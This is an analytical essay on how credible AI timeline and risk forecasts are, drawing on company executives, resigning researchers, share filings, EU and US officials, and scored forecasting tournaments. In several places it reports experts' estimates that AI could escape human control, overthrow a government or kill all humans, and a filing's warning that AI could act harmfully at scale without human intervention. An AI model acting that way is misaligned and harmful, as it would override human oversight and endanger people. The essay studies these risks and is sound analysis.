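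His comparison with nuclear power is harder to answer. Companies that build reactors have never advertised them by saying the reactors might end civilisation. When AI executives say this about AI, they must do so because it helps sell their products, because they believe it, or both.

A commenter under Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) suggested instead that companies had promised investors too much and wanted an excuse for failing to deliver. That theory fits the facts badly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that in the same week OpenAI announced a mathematical breakthrough and said it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

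### What staff say when they leave

Nolan's article is about Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quote his answer to the charge of hype: "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press, but that he had heard them express fear in private.

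Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed the researcher who had warned of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, also cites Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

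If the warnings are promotion, one would expect some things that one wouldn't expect if the staff believe them.

| Where to look | Promotion predicts | Sincere belief predicts | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private conversations | Less fear than in public | As much fear, or more | Coxon describes more fear in private |
| Claims about control | The company can handle the danger | Staff may admit that it can't | Hubinger says there is no plan yet for superintelligence |
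| Rules requested | Light ones, or ones that mainly hurt rivals | Ones that also bind the speaker | Amodei asks for strict rules for every frontier company |
| The company's own conduct | No sacrifice that hurts the business | Some costly restraint | Anthropic delays a training run, while development continues |

Hubinger's admission is the best evidence for deciding between the explanations. Kayser-Bril argues that companies stress the danger to present themselves as the only ones who can control it. But weeks before Anthropic offered its shares to the public, Hubinger wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track" to get one. That statement is hard to explain as marketing, because it casts doubt on Anthropic's ability to control the danger.

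The evidence about private conversations is weaker. VandeHei and Allen say they had talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded increasingly worried, but people talking to journalists know their words may reach the public. Coxon had already decided to sound the alarm. Historians know what tobacco executives said to each other largely because lawsuits forced the release of internal files, and similar files from AI companies would be better evidence than interviews.

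Share ownership can't show which side is right either. Employees of a company that is about to sell shares usually own some, but the two sides disagree about whether a warning of extinction raises or lowers the value of those shares. Resigning did cost Coxon money, though, because people who leave normally give up future pay and any shares they haven't yet earned.

The staff can also be sincere and wrong. Marks's observation about seniority may mean that people become more worried as they learn more, or that the most worried people joined early. A company that attracts recruits by taking the danger seriously will also end up with many employees who agree. Nolan notes that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10 percent median in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, but the survey question had no deadline and covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Hubinger put the chance of extinction alone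 within ten years at more than 10 percent, which is a much more pessimistic forecast.

A later statement by Christiano shows how easily such forecasts can be exaggerated when repeated. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, interviewed him in November, after he had joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke as a private citizen. Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, so the chance that it actually overthrows a government must be lower, unless every such system would certainly try and succeed.

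### Was a six-week delay expensive?

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that no incident had caused it. Its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model.

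An action is better evidence of sincerity than a statement only if an insincere company would find it too expensive. Let C be what a delay costs the business, B what the business gains by looking careful, and S the value that the company itself places on lowering the risk. A company that cares only about promotion will delay if B is greater than C. A worried company will delay if B + S is greater than C. The delay therefore tells them apart only when

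B < C < B + S

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, calculated how much the six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay, and thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic paused one training run but not its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the model that starts training in January can use what they have learned.

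Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a new frontier model to develop better ones would matter more. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

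Lifland's group wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, so a small number for a voluntary measure helps its case. Lifland did say which way he thought the estimate was off, and he gave Anthropic credit for the waiting period. The figure of 2 to 3 days doesn't measure C or the value of better security. A model released six weeks late can lose customers to a rival even if dangerous AI arrives on almost the same day. The figure is a good reply to anyone who counts all six weeks as extra time for humanity, but it can't show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing.

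The share price is more direct evidence about cost. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement. This suggests that investors saw little harm in the delay. If so, B may have been greater than C, and a purely promotional company would have done the same. But one morning's trading is weak evidence. The shares had been below $83 the week before and must have been at about $91.50 just before the rise, so they were already moving by similar amounts without such news.

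A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that, in addition to the delay, Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work, which is hard to do for show because those people stop producing what the company sells. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term, but not always.

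### Warnings written for shareholders

Amodei risks only embarrassment if a prediction in one of his essays is wrong. But a company that sells shares in the US has to tell investors about the risks, and investors can sue if it leaves out or misstates something important. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its October filing to risks, according to Ortutay, while SpaceX had devoted 38 of more than 250. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, about four and a half times as long as Meta's. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the section's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

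The warning shows that Anthropic considered extinction worth disclosing, but not how likely the company thinks extinction is. Investors sue over dangers that a company failed to mention, and hardly ever over dangers that it mentioned and that never came, so a company has little reason to leave a risk out. In the passages that Ortutay quotes, Anthropic gives neither a date nor a probability. It says that AI systems "could" take harmful actions at scale without human intervention, and that safety measures which fall behind "could adversely affect our business". Amodei's 6 to 12 months and Hubinger's 10 percent are much more specific, and neither of them gave his figure under the same threat of a lawsuit.

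Other statements to investors are more revealing because they don't flatter the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), published in September before the public filing, reports that Anthropic would admit that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and stress that it had to release new models continuously to stay competitive. Anthropic was therefore preparing to tell investors that it depended on a fast pace in the same month that its chief executive argued for slowing down.

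### Two hundred and fifty scientists

Companies also publish forecasts made by their users. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that 98 percent of the scientists it had surveyed expected AI to bring an important discovery in their field sooner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) gives the unrounded figure as 97.6 percent, or 244 of the 250 people who answered the question. The respondents were in a programme that gives academics expanded access to ChatGPT. They had applied to join it and then volunteered for a survey about AI, so the sample probably included few researchers who find AI useless.

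OpenAI's question asked respondents to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI, and to say how much AI would change that. Because OpenAI supplied the ten years and respondents didn't have to name a discovery, nobody can check their answers. The headline figure of 97.6 percent also includes everyone who expected any gain, whether a month or nine years.

About 72 percent of respondents expected AI to save at least three years on the discovery, while 64 people, or about a quarter, expected it to save less than that. The 72 percent includes the 21.6 percent of all respondents who expected it to save between seven and ten years. A saving of ten years would mean that the discovery took no time at all.

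Respondents also estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI, so they thought AI was saving them nearly half the time it would otherwise have taken. This estimate is at least about something they had experienced, but it relied on memory and guesswork, and OpenAI had no comparison group working without AI.

The same report contains better evidence, drawn from 580,186 scientific messages that 1,819 participants had sent to ChatGPT. These scientists mostly used it for reading and writing. Reading and acquiring knowledge made up 27.7 percent of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication made up 26.9 percent. Requests for AI to carry out research on its own from start to finish made up 0.4 percent. ChatGPT could still speed up their discoveries, but it can't supply funding, and 43.8 percent chose a lack of funding when OpenAI asked what held back their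 work. A larger share, 51.8 percent, chose a lack of time or staff.

OpenAI's survey deserves as little credit as a campaign group would get for surveying 250 people who had signed up for its newsletter and announcing that 98 percent of them feared AI. The survey fairly describes what some keen users hope for, and OpenAI has reason to publicise it, since it plans to expand the programme from 20,000 researchers to as many as 200,000.

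### Forecasters with a fund

Some forecasters invest based on their own predictions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that companies would spend vast sums on chips, data centres and electricity on the way there. He founded an investment firm to act on this view, and by 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion.

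Aschenbrenner's investments are a sign that he is sincere, because he loses money if the spending he forecasts doesn't come. But a fund can profit from belief in a forecast long before anyone knows whether it is true. Suppose it buys shares in a power company at $100, other investors read his essay and conclude that electricity will be scarce, and the price rises to $130. If the fund sells, it keeps the $30 whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2047. The fund could also be right about the date and still lose money if the profits went to companies whose shares it didn't own. High returns are therefore good evidence that he understood the market for AI shares, but only weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

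Large US funds have to publish most of their holdings in American shares every quarter. The reports come out weeks after the quarter ends and leave out some kinds of bets, but readers can use them to check whether a forecaster who still predicts a boom has begun to sell.

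## How do governments use AI forecasts?

People take a company's forecast more seriously once a government repeats it. In a speech on the budget on 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws and budgets, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it had not expected AI to "approach human reasoning" until about 2050, but that now "we expect this to happen already next year".

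The *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025) cites AI, along with natural disasters, as an example of what an inflexible budget handles badly. The EU plans its spending seven years at a time. Von der Leyen complained that it had allocated 90 percent of the current budget from the start and that less than 4 percent was flexible. She said it was impossible to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget.

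She used a confident forecast to argue that nobody can forecast, and despite the apparent contradiction, her argument is hard to refute. The EU would have needed a flexible budget just as much if she had said that the date for AI approaching human reasoning had moved from 2050 to 2035 instead of 2026. If it didn't happen in 2026, that would be one more surprise, which would also support a flexible budget. Because doubling or halving the number wouldn't change her conclusion, this was a legitimating use of the forecast.

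The Commission is an interested party too, because a flexible budget leaves more decisions for later, which the Commission would help make. Two months after the speech, von der Leyen proposed spending €2 trillion from 2028 to 2034 and called the plan "more flexible" in her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. The AI forecast probably had little to do with that, because the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the energy crisis, all of which she mentioned in May, had already convinced the Commission that it needed a more flexible budget.

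### Three executives as a source

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind the sentence. As Combs reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, the Commission eventually cited statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking her to withdraw the claim. It had 73 signatories that day, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later it had more than 200, according to Shrishak and Birhane's *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025). The signatories called the executives' words "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (quoted by the blogger peberanek in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025).

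They were right about the sourcing. All three men run companies that gain when governments expect powerful AI soon, and Amodei's 2024 essay was far more cautious than "we expect". Better sources were available. In early 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus's general AI question was 2030, and AI Impacts' newest survey put human-level machines at 2047. The first International AI Safety Report had come out that January, and one of the experts who advised on it was nominated by the EU.

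The critics seem to have missed another fault in the comparison with 2050. When the EU negotiated its budget, researchers were giving similar or slightly later dates, and AI Impacts' surveys gave roughly 2060 for high-level machine intelligence until 2022. The researchers' date had since moved 13 years earlier and von der Leyen's had moved 24, so part of the apparent acceleration came from asking different people.

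The Commission's answer was much more careful than the speech. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". The spokesperson added that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios. The surveys support the claim about faster progress, and von der Leyen could have made that claim in May instead without weakening her case for a flexible budget.

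### Was she right about 2026?

The signatories called her claim "unscientific and inaccurate". "Inaccurate" went too far, because even if the claim was badly sourced, nobody in November 2025 could know whether a prediction about 2026 was wrong. They asked her to retract it, to evaluate companies' claims diligently and to seek impartial evidence. Their requests didn't include an alternative date, so their own expectations can't be scored.

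The main difficulty is that "approach human reasoning" has no resolution criterion. On the weakest reading, AI only has to get closer to human reasoning than before, which would have been true in almost any recent year.

A more natural reading is that AI would do about as well as capable people on problems that take hard thinking. AI had reached that level by late 2026. AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, they wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they could finish programming tasks that take a skilled person many hours. If someone had described these systems to the officials who negotiated the budget in 2019 and 2020, I think most would have agreed that AI was approaching human reasoning.

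The most demanding reading requires AI to do nearly any cognitive task a person can, including unfamiliar work that lasts for months. By December 2026, no test had shown that AI could do this. Forecasters on Metaculus still expected a general AI system in 2030, although the question they were answering also requires a capable robot.

The critics' claim about the evidence is weaker than their claim about the sourcing. According to CADE Project's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*, the letter stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. But *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, describes what AI could and couldn't do at about the time of the letter. It had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical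 Olympiad and beaten doctors on certain diagnostic tests, but it failed to run a small vending machine business reliably and had trouble noticing a fourth stripe on an Adidas logo. It was reasonable to doubt von der Leyen's date on this evidence, but not to claim that nothing supported it.

The argument became harder to settle as people restated what she had said. MLex summarized her as saying that AI would *reach* human-level reasoning. The Lifeboat Foundation, which reposts technology news, used the headline *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*. Combs says the disputed statement was about superintelligence, a word the Commission president hadn't used. The Commission denied predicting "human-level AI", which is a stronger claim than the one in her speech.

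### When the forecast comes with a bill

A month before the speech, the European Commission had used a similar forecast to support a much more expensive proposal. It wrote in its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) that it expected the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and gave no source. Two paragraphs later it proposed AI gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 advanced processors. Europe's best comparable supercomputers had up to 25,000. The Commission wanted to mobilise €20 billion, partly from private investors, for up to five gigafactories.

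The date AGI arrives matters more here than it did in the budget speech, because processors become obsolete within a few years. A gigafactory built for an AGI that arrives in 2045 would need new processors several times before then. The Commission also argued that Europe needs the sites to compete and to depend less on other countries, and those reasons would hold even if AGI never came. An official who relies instead on the claim about AGI should give its source.

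This plan is the best example Shrishak and Birhane give of speculation turning into policy. They also cite a generative AI tool for Commission staff that will cost about €7 million over three years, and nearly €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. These examples are weaker because the staff tool has to be useful now, whatever happens with AGI, and the Commission had spent the cloud money before von der Leyen gave her speech.

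The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, opened the recommendations in its November 2024 annual report by calling for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The recommendation defines AGI but doesn't say when to expect it. Its case for urgency rests on competition with China. Joly describes a similar argument, in which promoters of a technology claim that latecomers will find no room. With no date to dispute, a sceptic has to show that China isn't racing or that being second would be tolerable.

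### Planning without a date

In 2023, as the UK prepared to host the first international summit on AI safety, its Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In one, AI disrupts the workforce, and in another it disappoints. A department can use the scenarios to test a policy, such as a retraining scheme, by asking how it would fare in each. If the scheme works in four of the five, the department can decide on it without first settling when AGI will arrive.

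When governments use scenarios without probabilities, officials can't tell whether to spend a tenth or half of their budget on preparing for the worst one, and a minister can still quote whichever one supports their position.

The International AI Safety Report, written by independent experts with an advisory panel that governments nominate, is more cautious still. The 2026 edition says that progress up to 2030 could slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research, and it doesn't choose between these possibilities. This accurately reflects what experts disagree about, but it gives governments no single forecast to quote in a speech.

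Negele and colleagues try to make their forecast definite enough to act on. After reviewing about 300 sources, they concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. They also state what would change their advice, which few people who cite forecasts do. They write that if roughly human-level systems are plausible within two decades, investment and institutions must reflect that, but if the wait is much longer, the response should differ.

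One can therefore apply the doubling test directly to their forecast. From 2025, their window was 5 to 15 years away. Doubling the wait gives 10 to 30 years, or 2035 to 2055, and half of that window lies beyond the two decades they set. Their case for urgency would then be a good deal weaker, so it depends on the forecast. Their main recommendation would also take little to carry out. They want the Commission's president to order a report on how Europe should prepare, which would be worth having even if their window were ten years too early.

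### Trump's answer in September 2026

The US government has rejected a forecast more firmly than any of these bodies has adopted one. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his warning about swarms of AI agents and called for a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. The next day, President Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). A day later, he told a conference that robots taking over the world was "not going to happen" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

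In these reported remarks, Trump cited no survey, model or official estimate, but he made two forecasts of his own. The first was "Won't happen". Taken literally, that means a probability of zero, but people also say it of things they consider merely unlikely. Whether he meant one in a hundred or one in a million makes a great difference to how much caution is justified. The second was "Whoever wins AI wins", which can be true only if AI becomes powerful enough to decide a contest between states. Amodei expects roughly the same. They disagree about whether anyone will be able to control such AI, and Trump gave no evidence on that point beyond the need for a "strong and smart" president.

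He did offer one figure. Mills (2026), in *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race*, reports his estimate that the US leads China by about a year. One can work out how much slowing down such a lead would allow. Let L be the lead in months, and let s be the speed of US progress after a slowdown, as a fraction of its normal speed. If China keeps going at what used to be the shared pace, the lead after t months is

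L − (1 − s)t

If the US has a 12-month lead and slows to half speed, China would need 24 months to catch up. This calculation is rough, since China might speed up, or might slow down too if its developers learn a lot from American models. Trump may also value a long lead more than a short one. Still, by his own figure, six months at half speed would shorten the lead by three months, so "we would lose to China" doesn't follow without further argument. Amodei had also proposed negotiating with China, which could reduce that loss.

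Trump's allies mostly attacked the motives of those giving the warning. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals, and said that companies feared being sued over a damaging cyberattack. Vice President JD Vance said he was concerned about AI, but that companies begging for regulation felt like "a Trojan horse", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). These suspicions are a fair reason to discount what Amodei says, but they aren't evidence about whether a swarm of agents could do what he described.

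The European Commission relied on Huang, among others, for its claim that AI would soon approach human reasoning. Huang, who was on stage when Trump phoned the conference, has also dismissed the risks of AI as overblown. These positions are compatible, and both suit a company that sells chips, because customers will buy more if they expect powerful AI soon and see no need to slow down.

The administration is more receptive to forecasts of growth. In January 2026 the White House published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), in which the Council of Economic Advisers compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and credits Trump with preparing for American dominance through infrastructure and deregulation. The council writes that AI has the "potential to significantly increase the GDP" of countries that embrace it, as quoted in Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure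 the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026). That wording is suitably cautious, but the comparison with the Industrial Revolution is no stronger as evidence than the warnings that Trump called a hoax.

The same government had acted quickly a few months earlier, when it didn't need a forecast because the models it was worried about already existed. In June 2026 it banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export control law, as the US had no AI safety law.

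### Why officials end up with the companies' numbers

For an official with an afternoon to find one sentence about the speed of AI progress, a chief executive's forecast is the easiest to use. The largest survey of researchers may be two years old and gives two dates 69 years apart, and the international scientific report gives no date. A chief executive has named a year in plain words, probably within the past month, and is famous enough that the official can defend the choice. The official needn't have been lobbied or be especially gullible to choose the executive's forecast.

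Officials often seem to check their sources only after making a claim, if they check at all. In November 2025 the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, claimed in a speech that AI was boosting patents, apparently on the basis of a discredited study. The Commission cited an article in *Nature* in support, but Science|Business, a research policy news service, found that the article did not cover AI's effect on patents and quoted several materials scientists who were rather sceptical of technology companies' claims. The ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission's reply to a document request contained at least one link generated by ChatGPT. The Commission answered that humans always oversee its use of AI, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. Neither case proves how von der Leyen's speechwriters worked, but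 both are consistent with staff looking for a reference to support a sentence they already have.

Officials who use a supplier's number can also take on the supplier's view of the problem. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines 31 texts about AI's future by technology commentators, both enthusiasts and people who fear catastrophe, and argues that the way they talk about time leaves less room for democratic choice. The study doesn't cover officials' decisions, so it can't establish that any government adopted these assumptions. The Commission's plan for gigafactories is better evidence. Within two paragraphs, officials move from AGI to processors, as a company selling AI would, without considering whether Europe could rent the models, regulate them or concentrate on using them well.

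Others then cite the official's statement as a source. A month after the open letter, Negele and colleagues opened their report with von der Leyen's sentence, as a sign that senior European policymakers now expect human-level AI soon. They add that the assumption is taking hold "across governments, industry and the expert community". But von der Leyen took her date from industry, so her statement is not independent of the companies' forecasts. Negele and colleagues base their own window of 2030 to 2040 on surveys, forecasting platforms and trends in computing power, and it does not depend on her speech.

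A government may have only the developer to ask about an unreleased or restricted model. In May 2026 Anthropic briefed the European Commission on the hacking abilities and risks of its Mythos model, as Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis confirmed in Agence Europe's *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic*. Later that month, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco to learn more about what the model could do and to ask Anthropic to make it available in Europe. They would therefore be judging the company's claims while asking it for a favour.

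## Whose forecasts have been accurate so far?

By late 2026, enough forecasts had come due to check who had been right. The widest comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, and sits on the LEAP panel. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most, AI experts did so somewhat less, and company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

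The table combines his figures with results from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which scores 421 volunteers who answered a survey by the group AI Digest. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

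| Question | When asked | Forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 2022 | Superforecasters 2.3%, domain experts 8.6% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers 40% | 40.7% |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Second half of 2025 | Todd 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
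| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | November–December 2025 | LEAP experts 14%, Todd 23% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | Public 3 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
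| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | April 2025 | AI 2027 $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| When will AI solve a major open mathematics problem? | December 2024 | AI Impacts respondents about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |
| Will AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2027? | August–September 2025 | LEAP experts 10% | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

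### Checking Todd's figures

Todd's ranking is mostly consistent with the original reports, but two of his figures need correcting. One is the best LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2025, which he gives as 53 percent. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* gives 33 percent, scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The experts underestimated the speed of progress by either figure, since their median forecast for the end of 2030 was 33 percent.

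The small number of problems makes the miss less dramatic, though. A commenter on FRI's report pointed out that the current set had only 15 problems, and that before GPT-5.2 the best models had solved one each. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14 percent for 2026 amounts to about two problems, so three more correct answers were enough to cover five years of forecast progress.

Todd also writes that most forecasters expected METR's 80 percent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that AI got there in April. Three hours was the public's median forecast. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That was above the public's forecast but still below those of the experts and superforecasters.

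Those two groups had still left themselves very little room. The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, with a little over eight months of the year left. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings, so the experts' median implies one doubling about every seven months. Earlier that month Kokotajlo had estimated four months, which would give

1.5 × 2^(8.4 / 4) ≈ 6.4 hours

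Todd forecast six hours. The experts may well have known about the faster trend that began in 2024 and expected it to fade. Todd made that mistake himself in 2025, when he often put his forecasts halfway between that trend and the older, slower one.

He also blames his habit of thinking in percentage points. When a score grows by a steady factor, going from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as going from 10 to 20, so a forecaster who sees the first step and expects another two points will guess far too low.

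The AI Digest volunteers are the main exception to his claim that almost everyone's forecasts were too slow. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was within a point of the result, although people with such views are often accused of believing the hype. They had some help because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2 to 24 percent while the survey was still open. Their forecasts were too low for cybersecurity tasks (62 percent against an actual 82) and simple computer tasks (60 against 72.6), and too high for a well-known programming test (88 against 80.9).

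Their accuracy doesn't show that their timelines are right, because someone can predict a test score well and still be wrong about what it implies for when human-level AI will arrive. Within the group, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did slightly worse than the rest, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The volunteers also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65 percent for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 the volunteers would have got by answering 50 percent each time.

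### The Olympiad and the superforecasters

Superforecasters had their worst results in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred. For an event that happened, the Brier score is (1 − p)², where p is the stated probability and lower scores are better.

| Result | Domain experts | Brier score | Superforecasters | Brier score |
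|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 0.58 | 9.7% | 0.82 |

These scores are a little harsh, because the results themselves set the bar. Participants forecast a range of scores or dates, and the table asks how much probability they gave to AI doing as well as it did. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes be surprised and sometimes not, so p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the expected score is

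∫₀¹ (1 − p)² dp = 1/3

Both groups did worse than 0.33, and the superforecasters did much worse. But all four results come from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one big surprise than four.

On the 38 tournament questions that had resolved, covering climate technology and weapons as well as AI, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic on the climate questions, which may explain the similarity. Domain experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median forecast was 60 times the true figure and the superforecasters' was 32 times.

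In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. The AI specialists may have understood something that the superforecasters missed, or they may have shared a general enthusiasm for their own subject that happened to make their forecasts more accurate this time. Four related questions are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

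Two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, were more accurate than the typical participant in either group. Taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the "no change" rule but not the trend. So far, extending the trend has been more accurate than using a panel's forecast, at least over two or three years.

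### Thirty years became 21 months

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The 2054 estimate was odd even when it was made, because researchers in the 2023 round had predicted that machines would do *every* task better than people by 2047, seven years earlier.

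Researchers' earlier forecasts were more accurate. After ChatGPT came out, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the first AI Impacts survey, from 2016, and judged the timing of the researchers' forecasts for 32 milestones "just right" overall. Researchers may therefore have begun underestimating the pace of progress only recently, which would fit Todd's explanation that the trend sped up in 2024.

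LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) is more informative because the panelists gave reasons. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. If the 2027 question is scored as a simple yes, the experts' median forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. Todd, who was usually more optimistic than the panel, gave only 7 percent for the end of 2027.

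Panelists with high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were within "a year or year and a half" of solving one of the problems. Panelists with low estimates mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who thought AI was very far from contributing anything serious to the problems. The president's forecast was much less accurate than Hassabis's, even though he had no product to sell.

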